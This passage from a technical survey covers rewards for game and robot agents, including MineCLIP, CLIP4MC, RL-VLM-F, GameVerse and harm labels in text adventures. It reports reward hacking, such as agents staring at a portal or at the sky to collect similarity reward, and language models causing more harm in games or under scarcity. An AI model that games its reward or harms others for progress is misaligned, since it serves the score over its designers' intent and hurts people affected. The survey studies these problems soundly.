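| Classifier added afterwards, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 |
| Classifier alone, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 |
| Llama 2 7B | 12.8 | 104 |
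| Llama 2 7B with an ethical instruction | 12.4 | 97 |

Training on points more than doubled the score and raised violations by 62%. The artificial conscience removed most of that increase but lowered the score by about 7%. Adding the classifier after training brought violations slightly lower but cut the score by nearly half. The advantage of adding it later is that the designer can change α or the principle without retraining the agent.

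The comparison is somewhat uneven because the conscience targeted several kinds of harm while each classifier targeted only one, and the table averages the total violations of the agents steered by classifiers. A classifier can do much better on its own target. Killings fell from 162 to 50 on the same scale when α was 1 and killing was the target. Steering an agent away from one kind of harm can also increase another. Killing and deception tended to move in opposite directions, probably because the games often offer a lie as the milder alternative to violence.

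The classifiers agreed with the labels 88.8% of the time on average and caught 89.6% of violations. At these rates, most flags for rare acts would be false alarms. Killing has nearly 100 positive examples and almost 20,000 negative ones, so a classifier would correctly flag about 90 killings and wrongly flag more than 2,000 choices that involved no killing. Mujtaba and colleagues dropped training examples on which crowdworkers disagreed.

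The ethical instruction given to Llama 2 is the closest thing here to a written principle, and it had little effect. But Llama 2 is a small, old model, and it was choosing the actions rather than judging them.

### Conduct of newer language models

*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 language models on the same 25 Infocom games, with the models choosing commands directly. The prompt told the models to finish the game, and the paper used the labels from 2021 to count harm. It measured progress by checkpoints on the main story, because the games' own scores often reward side activities.

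The models got much further than the 2021 agents. GPT-5 reached 37.8% of the checkpoints on average, and 70.0% with the official hint booklets. Its harm totals were 17.2 and 21.8, but these can't be compared with the earlier figures because the runs lasted up to 500 steps instead of 100.

Models that made similar progress could differ considerably in conduct. With the hint booklets, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both reached about 60% of the checkpoints, but their harm totals were 17.2 and 25.6. When Phan and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro continue from 500 to 800 steps without hints, its progress rose only from 23.2% to 25.4%, while its harm total rose from 15.9 to 39.8. A judge that scored only progress would give the run nearly the same score at 800 steps as at 500. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current ones.

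In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) placed 11 language models in survival scenarios that included a forbidden resource on which humans depended. Scarcity led many of the models to behave less ethically. A feedback signal representing guilt and satisfaction significantly reduced ethical violations.

In open-ended simulations like these, nobody can label every event in advance. *Survival Games* (2025) instead starts from a written description of each kind of wrongdoing and marks whether it occurs in the agent's behavior. In one example, an agent watches a man for a chance to get extra food from him, which counts as spying. This is close to judging by a constitution, although the marks are used to evaluate the agents, not to train them.

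### Constitutional training applied to play

The preference stage of constitutional training carries over to games fairly easily. A judge can compare two stretches of play against a principle about conduct, much as Motif's judge compared messages.

A stretch of play shows progress and conduct together, so a single preference label combines the two. If the agent steals a treasure in one clip and stands idle in the other, the label depends on how much the treasure counts against the theft. Bai and colleagues partly avoided this kind of problem by collecting separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. A game designer could similarly use the game score to measure progress and the judge to rate conduct, but would still have to choose how to weight them.

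*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) breaks the constitution of Anthropic's Claude models into individual behaviours, each with its own score and an adjustable weight in a language model's reward. For some behaviours, the grader also compares the response with new responses to an altered prompt, for instance one without the user's stated opinion. The equivalent in a game would be to replay a scene with one fact changed, which requires control over the game's state.

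Critique and revision, the other half of constitutional training, does not carry over directly to games. A chat model can rewrite its answer because it produced the whole text, but a game agent produces only the actions. If a critic thinks the agent should have bribed a guard instead of killing him, the agent has to play again to produce the improved episode, because the guard's response and everything after it depend on the game.

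Some methods allow a limited form of revision. The veto in Jiminy Cricket in effect revises an action before the agent takes it. TextQuests saves the game after every command and lets the agent return to any earlier step to replace a bad decision. After 500 steps, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had progressed more than 10 percentage points further with this feature than without it.

In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), the counterpart to the critique is feedback from a moral judge, who may be a person. When the agent breaks an obligation, the judge identifies the obligation it should have followed, and the agent refines its explicit rules. In one example, an agent that had chosen at random between two conflicting duties learns to put rescuing someone first. The correction applies to later situations with the same morally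 relevant facts but does not change the episode that prompted it.

### GameVerse: watch the failure and try again

For visual games, the nearest counterpart is to show the agent a video of its failure before the next attempt. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GameVerse*, tested this with seven VLMs on 15 games, from tic-tac-toe to the open-world western Red Dead Redemption 2. The procedure has four steps:

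1. The VLM plays, and the system records what it saw on the way to a failure.
2. The system finds an expert's video of the same task online.
3. The VLM compares the two videos and writes down what went wrong, for example that it aimed at the wrong support in Angry Birds.
4. These notes go into its prompt for the next attempt.

Unlike constitutional training, GameVerse leaves the model itself unchanged, so any improvement depends on the notes.

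The notes raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score by 6.5 points on a 100-point scale and GPT-4o-mini's by 1.6. Human beginners gained about 20. Nearly half of Gemini 2.5 Pro's gain came from Snake, where its results varied by about 30 points between trials. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the best players without the notes, gained only about 1 point, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that stronger models benefit more. The models often wrote down the right lesson and then failed to follow it, partly because they could not turn a plan into precise or timely key presses and clicks.

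GameVerse shows the model an expert video, whereas the chat model in critique and revision has no ideal answer to copy. A smaller experiment on three games tested the failure and expert videos separately. Watching only its own failures raised Qwen3-VL-32B's average score from 61.0 to 72.0, while watching only the expert raised it to 62.9. GPT-4o-mini gained more from the expert, improving from 45.6 to 61.9, compared with 50.8 after watching only its failures. Both models did best with both videos. Self-criticism alone can therefore help, but a weaker player may need to be shown what to do.

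GameVerse also uses a VLM as a judge, for the seven of its 15 games that lack usable scores of their own. Gemini 3 Pro lists the milestones in an expert's video, each with a time, a title and a description. It then checks the agent's video against that list, and the score is the fraction of milestones reached. People checked the milestones and the final results, and found occasional hallucinations. The scores can be coarse. In the role-playing game Genshin Impact, every model received 14.3 both with and without the notes, which is what one milestone out of seven would give.

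Both the notes and the milestones concern progress, so an agent in Red Dead Redemption 2 that shot bystanders on its way to a milestone would score the same as one that harmed nobody.

A search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no study that gives the judge of a visual game agent a written list of principles, although a single search could have missed one. The closest match, *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), gives written constitutions to the players in a team game about gathering resources. One constitution requires the players to be helpful, harmless and honest, and forbids attacks and theft. These rules guide the players' actions, but no judge rewards the players for following them.

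## MineCLIP: scoring Minecraft video by its match to a sentence

In *MineDojo*, Fan and colleagues built MineCLIP, an embedding model used to judge Minecraft video, and trained agents on its scores. An embedding model returns only a similarity score and can't follow instructions, so a constitution would be useless to it.

Minecraft has no score to maximise and no fixed storyline. Fan and colleagues defined more than 3,000 tasks for it, each described in English. The game's internal state shows whether the agent has succeeded at about half of these tasks, but not at the others, such as building a haunted house. The researchers therefore wanted a reward that needed only the description.

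### Matching clips to sentences

MineCLIP starts from CLIP and trains it further on YouTube videos of players talking about their game. The researchers collected more than 730,000 videos and searched the transcripts for the names of Minecraft's creatures, blocks and items. They cut out a piece of transcript and a clip of 8 to 16 seconds around each match. This gave them 640,000 training pairs without anyone labelling a clip.

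The training is contrastive, which means that the model learns to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. It receives a batch of clips and sentences and has to predict which sentence belongs to which clip. Let $v$ be the embedding of a clip and $t_i$ the embedding of sentence $i$, both scaled to length 1, so that $v \cdot t_i$ is the cosine similarity. The predicted probability that sentence $i$ belongs to the clip is

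$$P(t_i \mid v) = \frac{e^{v \cdot t_i / \lambda}}{\sum_j e^{v \cdot t_j / \lambda}}$$

The constant λ, called the temperature, controls how much small differences in cosine affect the probabilities. With λ at 0.05, cosines of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss is the negative logarithm of the right sentence's probability, so training moves matching embeddings closer together and the others further apart. A second loss does the same for each sentence, using the probability of its matching clip.

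This procedure doesn't require the model to recognise progress. A clip of a player walking towards a cow and a clip of the player milking it both fit "milk a cow" far better than they fit a sentence about caves. The model can match either clip to the right sentence largely by detecting the cow.

MineCLIP reads 16 frames from each clip. One version averages the frames' embeddings, so a clip played backwards would get the same score. A second version uses a small transformer, a network that can take the frames' order into account, to combine the embeddings.

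### From a match to a reward

At every step of play, MineCLIP scores the agent's latest 16 frames. Minecraft normally updates 20 times a second, so these frames cover 0.8 seconds if each step takes one update. MineCLIP was trained on much longer clips, and most tasks also take longer than 0.8 seconds.

MineCLIP compares the frames with the task's description and with several descriptions of other tasks. For shearing a sheep, the alternatives might include "milk a cow" and "hunt a sheep". The formula above turns the similarities into a probability $P_G$ for the right task, and the reward is

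$$r = \max\left(P_G - \frac{1}{N},\ 0\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of descriptions. With four descriptions, a random guess would give 0.25, so a probability of 0.70 earns 0.45 and a probability of 0.20 earns nothing. This small correction had a large effect. Without it, success at hunting a cow fell from 83.5% to zero and success at milking one from 64.5% to 8.6%.

The reward is absolute, meaning that it depends only on the current state (here, the last 16 frames). Fan and colleagues found that it worked well for moving creatures but poorly for static objects. An agent looking for a nether portal, a gateway to another world, could learn to "stare at the object of interest" and never go through it. For such tasks they used the change in probability instead:

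$$r_t = P_{G,t} - P_{G,t-1}$$

This is a relative reward, which the agent gets for reaching a state that is better than an earlier one. The agent gets nothing for staring because the probability stops rising. On the animal tasks, however, the relative reward did badly, with success rates between 0% and 7.6%.

MineCLIP's reward also got worse when the agent moved jerkily. Early in training, the agent's camera jerked about in a way that human players' cameras do not, so the researchers added a penalty for abrupt changes in the agent's behaviour to make its video look more like MineCLIP's training clips.

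### Success rates

The table shows each agent's average success rate, in percent, over three training runs. On the first eight tasks, every agent also received a reward from the game for success. The hand-written rewards used information from the game engine, such as the distance to the nearest cow.

| Task | MineCLIP, transformer | MineCLIP, averaging | Hand-written reward | Success reward alone | Original CLIP |
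|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5 | 6.5 | 62.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5 | 0.0 | 48.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1 | 0.6 | 52.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1 | 0.0 | 41.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Fight a spider | 80.5 | 60.1 | 87.5 | 47.8 | 0.0 |
| Fight a zombie | 47.3 | 72.3 | 49.8 | 8.8 | 0.0 |
| Fight a zombie pigman | 1.6 | 0.0 | 13.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Fight an enderman | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
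| Find a nether portal | 37.4 | 89.8 | – | – | 26.3 |
| Find an ocean | 33.4 | 54.3 | – | – | 9.9 |
| Dig a hole | 91.6 | 88.1 | – | – | 0.0 |
| Lay a carpet | 97.6 | 98.8 | – | – | 0.0 |

MineCLIP's reward clearly helped. On the animal tasks, agents with only the success reward almost never succeeded by chance, so they had little to learn from. Training on Minecraft video was essential, since adding a reward from the original CLIP worked worse than adding none. This may be because Minecraft's blocky creatures look so unlike real animals.

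Fan and colleagues call MineCLIP competitive with hand-written rewards because they found no significant difference in a statistical test. With eight tasks and results that varied widely between runs, the test could easily have missed a real difference. MineCLIP's 64.5% success rate at milking a cow, for example, has a spread of 37 points. Across the eight tasks, the transformer version averaged 37% success and the hand-written rewards 45%, and MineCLIP was far behind on both sheep tasks.

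The game has no success check for the last four tasks, so MineCLIP was used to judge success as well as to provide the reward. To test these judgments, people picked out 100 successes and 100 failures for each task. MineCLIP's classifications matched theirs with an F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses, of at least 97 out of 100. But agreement on fixed examples does not guarantee agreement on the play of an agent trained to raise the MineCLIP score. MineCLIP was also less accurate on more complex goals in YouTube clips, with an F1 score of 64 for building a house.

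MineCLIP can score a new task from just a new sentence. An agent trained on the 12 tasks at first succeeded at hunting pigs only 1.3% of the time. After further training on MineCLIP's score for "hunt a pig" together with the success reward, it succeeded 46% of the time.

### High scores without progress

The staring agent exploited a weakness common to similarity rewards. *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft* (Jiang, Yue and colleagues, 2023) reports that MineCLIP gives a similarly high reward whenever the target is on the screen, whatever the agent is doing. An agent ten steps from a cow therefore gets little guidance on whether to approach.

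An agent can earn MineCLIP's reward without a target in view. When Jiang and colleagues trained an agent to hunt chickens using rewards from the released version of MineCLIP, it tended to keep looking at the sky and never succeeded. They attribute this to the YouTube training data, in which players often talk about one thing while the video shows another.

The score may also fail to rise when an agent plays well. In *Preference VLM*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025) plotted a similarity score over an expert's demonstration of a robot opening a door. The score was noisy and followed the progress only loosely. An agent training on such a score would sometimes lose reward for doing the right thing.

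In the Minecraft experiments, the success reward limits the damage the similarity reward can do. Jiang and colleagues gave 100 for success and multiplied the similarity reward by 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.99, even a perfect match at every step forever would be worth less than 0.1 / (1 − 0.99), or 10, so an agent that can finish the task soon earns more by doing so. Because the success reward is so much larger, these success rates do not measure how well the similarity score would work alone.

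### CLIP4MC and the size of the cow

Jiang and colleagues tried to fix MineCLIP by first cleaning the data: they transcribed the audio again, trimmed clips in which the scene changed, and kept the half of the video-text pairs that matched best. They then trained a new model, CLIP4MC, whose score was meant to rise as the agent neared its goal.

For this they needed a measure of progress that they could compute for any YouTube clip. They chose the size of the target on the screen, since a cow looks bigger as the player approaches. Their first attempt gave less weight to clips with a small target, but it failed because the model still learned to separate matching pairs from mismatched ones. They then deliberately mislabelled some of the matching clips as mismatches, with probability

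$$P_{\text{swap}} = 0.5 \times \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\text{share of the frame}}{0.02}\right)$$

A cow's label is swapped a quarter of the time when the cow fills 1% of the frame, and never when it fills 2% or more. This makes the model less confident about distant cows, so its score rises as the agent approaches one.

The next table compares three judges, with average success rates in percent over four training runs.

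| Task | Released MineCLIP | MineCLIP on cleaned data | CLIP4MC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 84.1 | 84.4 | 84.5 |
| Shear a sheep | 73.2 | 71.6 | 74.6 |
| Fight a spider | 82.7 | 75.4 | 85.8 |
| Fight a zombie | 57.4 | 63.6 | 70.4 |
| Hunt a cow | 11.6 | 17.3 | 39.8 |
| Hunt a sheep | 28.5 | 33.0 | 45.9 |
| Hunt a pig | 1.5 | 14.1 | 30.6 |
| Hunt a chicken | 0.0 | 15.3 | 26.1 |

Most of the gain came in the hunts, where the animal runs away after the first hit and the agent has to chase it. In the other tasks, the target stays nearby or attacks, so the agent has less need to know whether it is getting closer.

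In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, agents trained with the released MineCLIP successfully hunted a cow 11.6% of the time, compared with 83.5% in the original experiments. Unlike the original set-up, theirs did not penalize jerky movement or have the agent imitate its own best episodes. A similarity reward may therefore need a good deal of support from the rest of the training.

Jiang and colleagues also measured how closely each judge's reward followed the cow's size on the screen over 5,000 steps of play. The correlation was 0.62 for the released MineCLIP, 0.66 after the cleaning and 0.81 for CLIP4MC. This confirms that the training had its intended effect, but size is only a proxy for progress, and an agent that stood in front of a cow would still score well. Some tasks also have nothing to measure. When the task is to dig a hole, there is no hole on the screen until the agent has dug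 one, and they expected no benefit from the swapping there.

A model that matched clips with sentences more accurately did not always provide a better reward. A model trained on data filtered without regard to the target's size was slightly better at matching, but after half a million steps, agents trained on its score succeeded at hunting cows 0.7% of the time, compared with 15.6% for agents trained on the score of the model whose data was filtered by target size.

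### General models without game training

Two studies from 2023 used general CLIP-style models without modifying them. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli, Baveja and colleagues, 2023) trained agents in Playhouse, a simulated home where they find, lift and move objects, and on an emulated Android phone, where they open apps. As in MineCLIP, the method converts the similarities to the goal and to other goals into a probability. But the agent receives 1 if the probability exceeds a threshold β and 0 otherwise. The episode ends at the first 1, so the agent can't collect more reward by staring at the object. However, it also gets no guidance until the probability exceeds β.

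These agents never received the true reward during training, so they provide a cleaner test of the judge than the first eight tasks in Minecraft. The true reward rose along with the judge's, with a steady gap between them, and Baumli and colleagues saw no reward hacking within their training budget. They also compared judges with 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Larger judges detected success more accurately, and agents trained on their rewards did better on goals held back for testing. MineCLIP has only 150 million parameters, which may partly explain its weakness.

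The wording of the goal made a considerable difference. On the phone, agents did better with "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android" than with "Open [TASK]". The researchers suspect this is because CLIP learned from captions, which describe what a picture shows. A designer therefore has to describe the finished state and may have to try several phrasings.

Rocamonde and colleagues dealt with irrelevant details by adding a second sentence. For the kneeling humanoid, this baseline was simply "a humanoid robot". The direction from the baseline's embedding $b$ to the goal's embedding $g$ should capture the kneeling and leave out whatever the two sentences share. Their reward moves the image's embedding $s$ part of the way onto the line $L$ through $b$ and $g$, and then measures how close it is to the goal:

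$$r = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left\| \alpha\, \text{proj}_L\, s + (1-\alpha)\, s - g \right\|^2$$

All three embeddings have length 1. When α is 0, the squared distance is $2 - 2\, s \cdot g$, so the formula gives cosine similarity. When α is 1, only the position along the line counts. Values in between usually worked best, because the line may miss something relevant. In MountainCar with realistic textures, the projection produced a reward that rose much like the slope of the hill.

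Model size also mattered here, as the humanoid learned poses such as kneeling and the splits only with the largest publicly available CLIP model. Rocamonde and colleagues expected larger models to overcome most of the remaining limitations. However, their successes are poses that a single picture can show, unlike an activity such as hunting a cow.

### Similarity rewards in 2025 and 2026

At least two recent papers use similarity rewards in Minecraft as baselines for other methods. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) uses plain cosine similarity from CLIP, and *FOUNDER* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses MineCLIP's score. FOUNDER's own method turns a sentence or video into a goal state inside a learned model of the environment and rewards the agent according to how many steps away that state appears to be.

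Its experiments on simulated robots include a version that rewards cosine similarity to the goal state instead. With a two-legged walker, this version performed about as well as the full method at standing, with normalised scores of 1.02 and 1.01, but scored 0.19 at walking, compared with 0.94 for the full method. The researchers attribute such failures to reward hacking. The similarity version scored higher on one kitchen task, turning on a burner, but averaged 0.52 over all tasks, compared with 0.81 for the full method.

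Similarity can still be useful if the agent can't be rewarded twice for the same match. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) compares the steps of a failed attempt with those of a reference attempt, but rewards only matches further along than any it has already rewarded, so repeating an earlier step adds no reward, however closely it matches.

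## RL-VLM-F: comparing pairs of images

RL-VLM-F trains an agent on a VLM's comparisons of pairs of images. Wang and colleagues tested it on seven tasks, none of which is a video game. One is a classic control task, balancing a pole on a cart, and the other six are manipulation tasks in simulation. In three of these, a robot arm opens a drawer, pushes a soccer ball into a goal or sweeps a cube into a hole. In the other three, the agent folds a cloth, straightens a rope or moves a glass of water without spilling it.

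RL-VLM-F matters here because later work on games built on it. *VLM-AR3L*, which trains agents in Minecraft, reuses part of RL-VLM-F's code, repeats six of its seven tasks and uses it as the main baseline.

### The training loop

Training starts with a random policy, an untrained reward model and a short description of the goal, such as "to open the drawer". It then repeats six steps:

1. The agent acts, and the system stores its experience together with an image of each step.
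2. At regular intervals, the system draws pairs of images at random from the store.
3. The VLM describes both images and says whether they differ in how well they achieve the goal.
4. In a second query, the VLM receives its own description without the images. It answers 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is better, and −1 if it is unsure or there is no difference.
5. The reward model learns from the labels through the Bradley-Terry formula.
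6. The updated reward model recomputes the reward for all the stored experience.

In the robot-arm tasks, the system drew 40 pairs every 4,000 steps, up to a maximum of 20,000 pairs. Only the goal description in the prompt changed from task to task. The judge gets no other guidance, such as a constitution.

The reward model consists of three small image networks that each return a score between −1 and 1. Two scores can differ by at most 2, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives a predicted probability of at most 0.88. This limit keeps a wrong label from pushing the predicted probability of the wrong answer close to 1.

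RL-VLM-F discards pairs labeled −1, so its reward model gets no direct evidence that two images are equally good. Motif, by contrast, kept its "neither" labels.

### Judging the agent's own play

Unlike Motif, RL-VLM-F needs no fixed collection of earlier play. Its reward model keeps learning while the agent trains, so the labels cover new situations as the agent reaches them. Once the agent has learned to pull the drawer halfway out, for example, the judge can compare images of half-open drawers with images of closed ones. The Pong agent that repeated the same rally endlessly was trained without such later labels, which could have corrected its behavior.

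The drawback is that the reward keeps changing. The agent learns from the same stored experience many times, and a reward stored early in training may no longer match the one the current reward model would give. For example, a half-open drawer might score highly until the agent first opens one fully. Recomputing the stored rewards with the current model keeps them consistent with each other.

The published procedure draws pairs from all the stored images, old and new, so images from new play are labeled only gradually. If the store keeps everything, the latest 4,000 images make up 4% of it after 100,000 steps, and about 8% of pairs include one of them. The old images are still useful, because a pair with one early and one late image is likely to show a large difference in progress, which makes it easier to judge.

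### Preference labels and raw scores

Wang and colleagues kept the learning algorithm and its settings the same and changed only the source of the reward. One alternative had the VLM score a single image from 0 to 1 and trained a reward model to predict that score. Others used image-text similarity scores from CLIP or BLIP-2. As a reference, they also trained agents on ground-truth preferences computed from each benchmark's own reward function.

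RL-VLM-F did better than the raw VLM scores on all seven tasks. The similarity scores solved only the pole-balancing task. RL-VLM-F also matched or exceeded the ground-truth preferences on every task except cloth folding.

RL-VLM-F did better than the ground-truth preferences at sweeping the cube into the hole. The researchers suspect this is because the benchmark's reward function gives credit for grasping the cube, which the robot doesn't need to do, while the VLM's goal description mentions only the distance between the cube and the hole. The "ground truth" in these comparisons is a designer's reward function, with flaws of its own.

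A later rerun supports the main result. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge, *VLM-AR3L* reports a 100% success rate for RL-VLM-F on all six shared tasks. But agents trained with CLIP's similarity score as the reward also reached 100% on the rope and soccer tasks, where they had done poorly in the original experiments. The rerun counts only the best checkpoint from each training run, tested on five episodes, which favours methods that succeed only briefly during training.

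Raw scores can fail on the drawer task. Early in training the drawer is nearly always closed, so the VLM gives most images a score of 0. The reward model can then keep its error low by predicting 0 for every image, and the agent learns nothing. A comparison can still favour an image in which the drawer is slightly open.

This failure may come as much from how the reward model was trained as from what the judge was asked. In *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked a VLM to rate individual images or clips on a scale such as "very bad" to "very good". Bad ratings dominated at first, which is the same imbalance. They then put examples of every rating level in each training batch, gave rare ratings more weight, and used a loss less sensitive to wrong labels. They report that their method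 significantly outperforms earlier ways of getting rewards from VLMs.

Luu and colleagues also point out disadvantages of comparisons. Each query has to include two clips, which roughly doubles its size, and the VLM may rate one of two equally bad clips as better. If the VLM answers that it is unsure, RL-VLM-F discards the answer and the query is wasted.

### Accuracy and the distance between images

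Wang and colleagues expected the VLM to do worse at comparing similar images, as a person would. They sorted image pairs into ten groups by the difference in progress towards the goal, then checked the VLM's labels against the ground truth. In general, the larger the difference, the more often the VLM was right and the less often it was wrong or unsure. This pattern was clearest in the pole-balancing, drawer and soccer tasks. The VLM gave more correct than incorrect labels on every task.

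The table compares four judges using exact figures from later papers. The figures for two of them come from *VLM-AR3L*. Those for Gemini, when given three frames per clip, come from *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling*, and those for Ovis2, an open model, come from *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*.

| Judge | Opening a drawer | Range across tasks |
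|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84% | 70% to 91% (six tasks) |
| Gemini, three frames per clip | 70% | 69% to 81% (four tasks) |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 65% | 60% to 81% (six tasks) |
| Ovis2, 16 billion parameters | 48% | 48% to 59% (four tasks) |

Guessing gives about 50%, so Ovis2 was useless for judging the drawer. These figures don't strictly rank the models, because the papers used different image pairs. The Ovis2 test paired every image from two expert attempts with every other, so many pairs were neighbouring images that looked almost the same. The camera view also differed, with the drawer centred for Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1-nano but the default view used for Ovis2.

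Ovis2 also favored the second image, choosing it at least 80% of the time on all four tasks and 94% of the time on the window-opening task, even though the test showed each pair in both orders. Randomizing the order during training limits the harm. Similar pairs then get contradictory labels, which push the images' scores together, so the bias mostly weakens the reward instead of directing the agent towards something wrong.

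### Describing the images before choosing

The separate labelling step (step 4) helped in the original experiments. When the VLM had to describe the images and give the label in a single query, the agent did worse on three of the four tasks tested.

Whether it helps to describe the images before comparing them depends on the model and the task. *VLM-AR3L* tested Gemini 2.0 Flash both ways, asking for a label immediately or asking for descriptions first and a label in a second query. On the six tasks it shares with RL-VLM-F, describing the images first raised accuracy from 58% to 70% for the glass of water and from 73% to 87% for the soccer ball, and made little or no difference on the others. But on a Minecraft task of fighting a spider, it lowered accuracy from 82% to 62%. Descriptions helped GPT-4.1-nano on nine of ten tasks, while Phi-3.5, a small open model, often did best with a plain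 yes-or-no question. With only 100 pairs per task, differences of a few points mean little, but a designer still has to test the prompt on the chosen model and task.

### A noisy reward

Wang and colleagues also plotted the learned reward over an expert's attempt at each of the three robot-arm tasks. Ideally, this reward would rise steadily as the expert approaches the goal. The learned reward followed progress more closely than the raw VLM scores or the similarity scores did, but it was noisy and had many local minima, where the reward falls before rising again.

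On two of the three tasks, the reward was highest when progress was greatest. The exception was sweeping the cube into the hole, where the agent still did better than it did with ground-truth preferences. A reward can therefore be wrong at points along an expert's path and still lead to a good policy. It can also be right along the whole path and lead to a bad policy, because the path doesn't show how much reward the agent would get for behaviour that no expert would try.

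*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping* tested the method with weaker judges and more varied scenes. Müller and Kudenko added RL-VLM-F's reward to a reward for success, using Ovis2 for robot-arm tasks and Qwen3-VL, an open model with 8 billion parameters, for simulated kitchen tasks. The added reward sped up learning on two of the five tasks in the main comparison and led to worse policies on the other three.

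| Task | Label accuracy | Effect of adding RL-VLM-F's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Open a window | 55% | Helped |
| Press a button | 59% | Harmed |
| Flip a light switch | 60% | Harmed |
| Turn on a burner | 70% | Harmed |
| Open a microwave | 75% | Helped |

Label accuracy did not predict which tasks would benefit. The window task had the least accurate labels and still gained, while the burner task had fairly accurate labels and lost. Which pairs the judge mislabels probably matters more than how many, since even a few errors can give the highest reward to the wrong state.

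Their remedy is potential-based shaping, which rewards changes in the reward model's score. Let $\Phi(s)$ be that score for state $s$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 0.9. The agent receives

$$r' = r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $r$ is the reward for success and $s'$ is the next state. With γ at 0.99, moving from a state with a score of 0.2 to one with 0.6 adds 0.39, and moving back subtracts 0.40. The agent can't profit by going back and forth, or by staying in a state that the judge overrates. Provided that the score is set to zero at the end of an episode, any policy that is best for the success reward alone is also best for the combined reward.

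Wrong labels can then slow learning but can't change which policy is best. In a test with simulated labels that were always wrong, the agent still learned to open a door. But the guarantee requires a correct reward for success, which many game tasks lack. RL-VLM-F was designed for tasks without such a reward.

### Conditions that helped the judge

The tasks mostly suited a judge that looks at still images, because a single image can show whether a drawer is open or a rope is straight. Pole balancing fits less well, because an image shows the pole's angle but not how fast it is falling. Similarly, an image of a player beside a cow does not show whether the player has just arrived or is about to leave.

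For the robot-arm tasks, Wang and colleagues adjusted the camera to show the object clearly near the centre, and used the simulator to make the robot transparent so that the VLM would focus on the object. With the robot hidden, the images don't show whether the arm is approaching the drawer or moving away from it. This mattered less because the arm started close to the object. The researchers suggest that image editing could remove a real robot from the picture. In a game, the judge often has to assess the character's own movements, so hiding the character would remove the information it needs.

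The agents also had better information than the judge. Their policies received measurements such as object positions, while the judge and the reward model worked from images. An agent that plays from the screen has to learn to recognise objects as well as to act.

Gemini-Pro, which judged the other six tasks, did poorly on cloth folding, possibly because a crumpled cloth is hard to interpret. The researchers replaced it with GPT-4V, which led to much better folding. Usage limits restricted GPT-4V to 500 comparisons and kept them from trying it on all the tasks. Even with GPT-4V, cloth folding was the only task on which RL-VLM-F fell short of ground-truth preferences.

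### Adding people or removing the reward model

PrefVLM, the method of Ghosh and colleagues, sends some of the comparisons to people. Its judge is an embedding model that adds up the similarity scores over two clips of 50 steps each and prefers the clip with the higher total. The system then checks how well each label fits the reward model's current prediction, using

$$D = -\ln P(\text{labelled winner})$$

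D is 0.11 if the reward model gives the labelled winner a probability of 0.9, and 3.0 if it gives 0.05. The system keeps labels with a low D, reverses those with a very high D, and asks people to label some of the pairs in between. The human labels train the reward model and adapt the embedding model to the task.

On five robot-arm tasks, PrefVLM with 1,000 human labels matched a standard method with 2,000. After adapting to one task, it needed only 500 on a related one. Without any human labels, it failed even when it filtered out suspect labels. The filter relies on a reward model that learned from the same bad labels, so it can reinforce their errors. This failure may not carry over to VLMs that answer in text, whose labels were good enough to train RL-VLM-F's agents without human help.

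PLARE, the method of *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling*, shows the VLM the first, middle and last frames of each clip, so the VLM can detect some change over time. To train the policy on the resulting labels, PLARE replaces each clip's total reward in the Bradley-Terry formula with

$$\sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action and α is a constant. Training therefore makes the actions in the preferred clip more probable relative to those in the other clip.

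PLARE learns only from recorded attempts, about half of them successful. With 10,000 comparisons per task, it succeeded 70.0% of the time on average across four robot-arm tasks, compared with 61.7% for RL-VLM-F trained on the same labels. PLARE's type of training reached 78.3% with ground-truth labels, and imitating all the recorded attempts reached 51.9%. The comparison puts RL-VLM-F at a disadvantage because it is designed to label new play as the agent improves, and here it had only the recordings.

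Removing the reward model makes training faster and leaves fewer settings to tune. But without it, PLARE has no reward for actions missing from the recorded data, so it can't improve through trial and error as RL-VLM-F can.

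## VLM-AR3L: judging progress between two moments in Minecraft

RL-VLM-F learns to score each image separately. When the task is to open a drawer, the score only has to track how far it is open. In Minecraft, the agent keeps seeing new views, and the reward model has to place all of them on one scale, from a distant cow behind a tree to a cow that fills the screen. VLM-AR3L keeps this score and adds a second reward for whether the view has improved over the last few moments. Its developers tested it on six of RL-VLM-F's tasks and four Minecraft tasks: fighting a spider, milking a cow, shearing a sheep and hunting a cow. In each Minecraft task, the agent starts near the animal and already holds the tool it needs.

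### Two reward models from the same labels

For every 1,000 steps of play, the system draws 50 pairs of images and asks a VLM which image shows more progress toward a goal such as "milk a cow". As in RL-VLM-F, the VLM can also answer that it is unsure or that there is no difference. The system trains two reward models on these labels.

The first works like the one in RL-VLM-F, and its score for the current image serves as an absolute reward.

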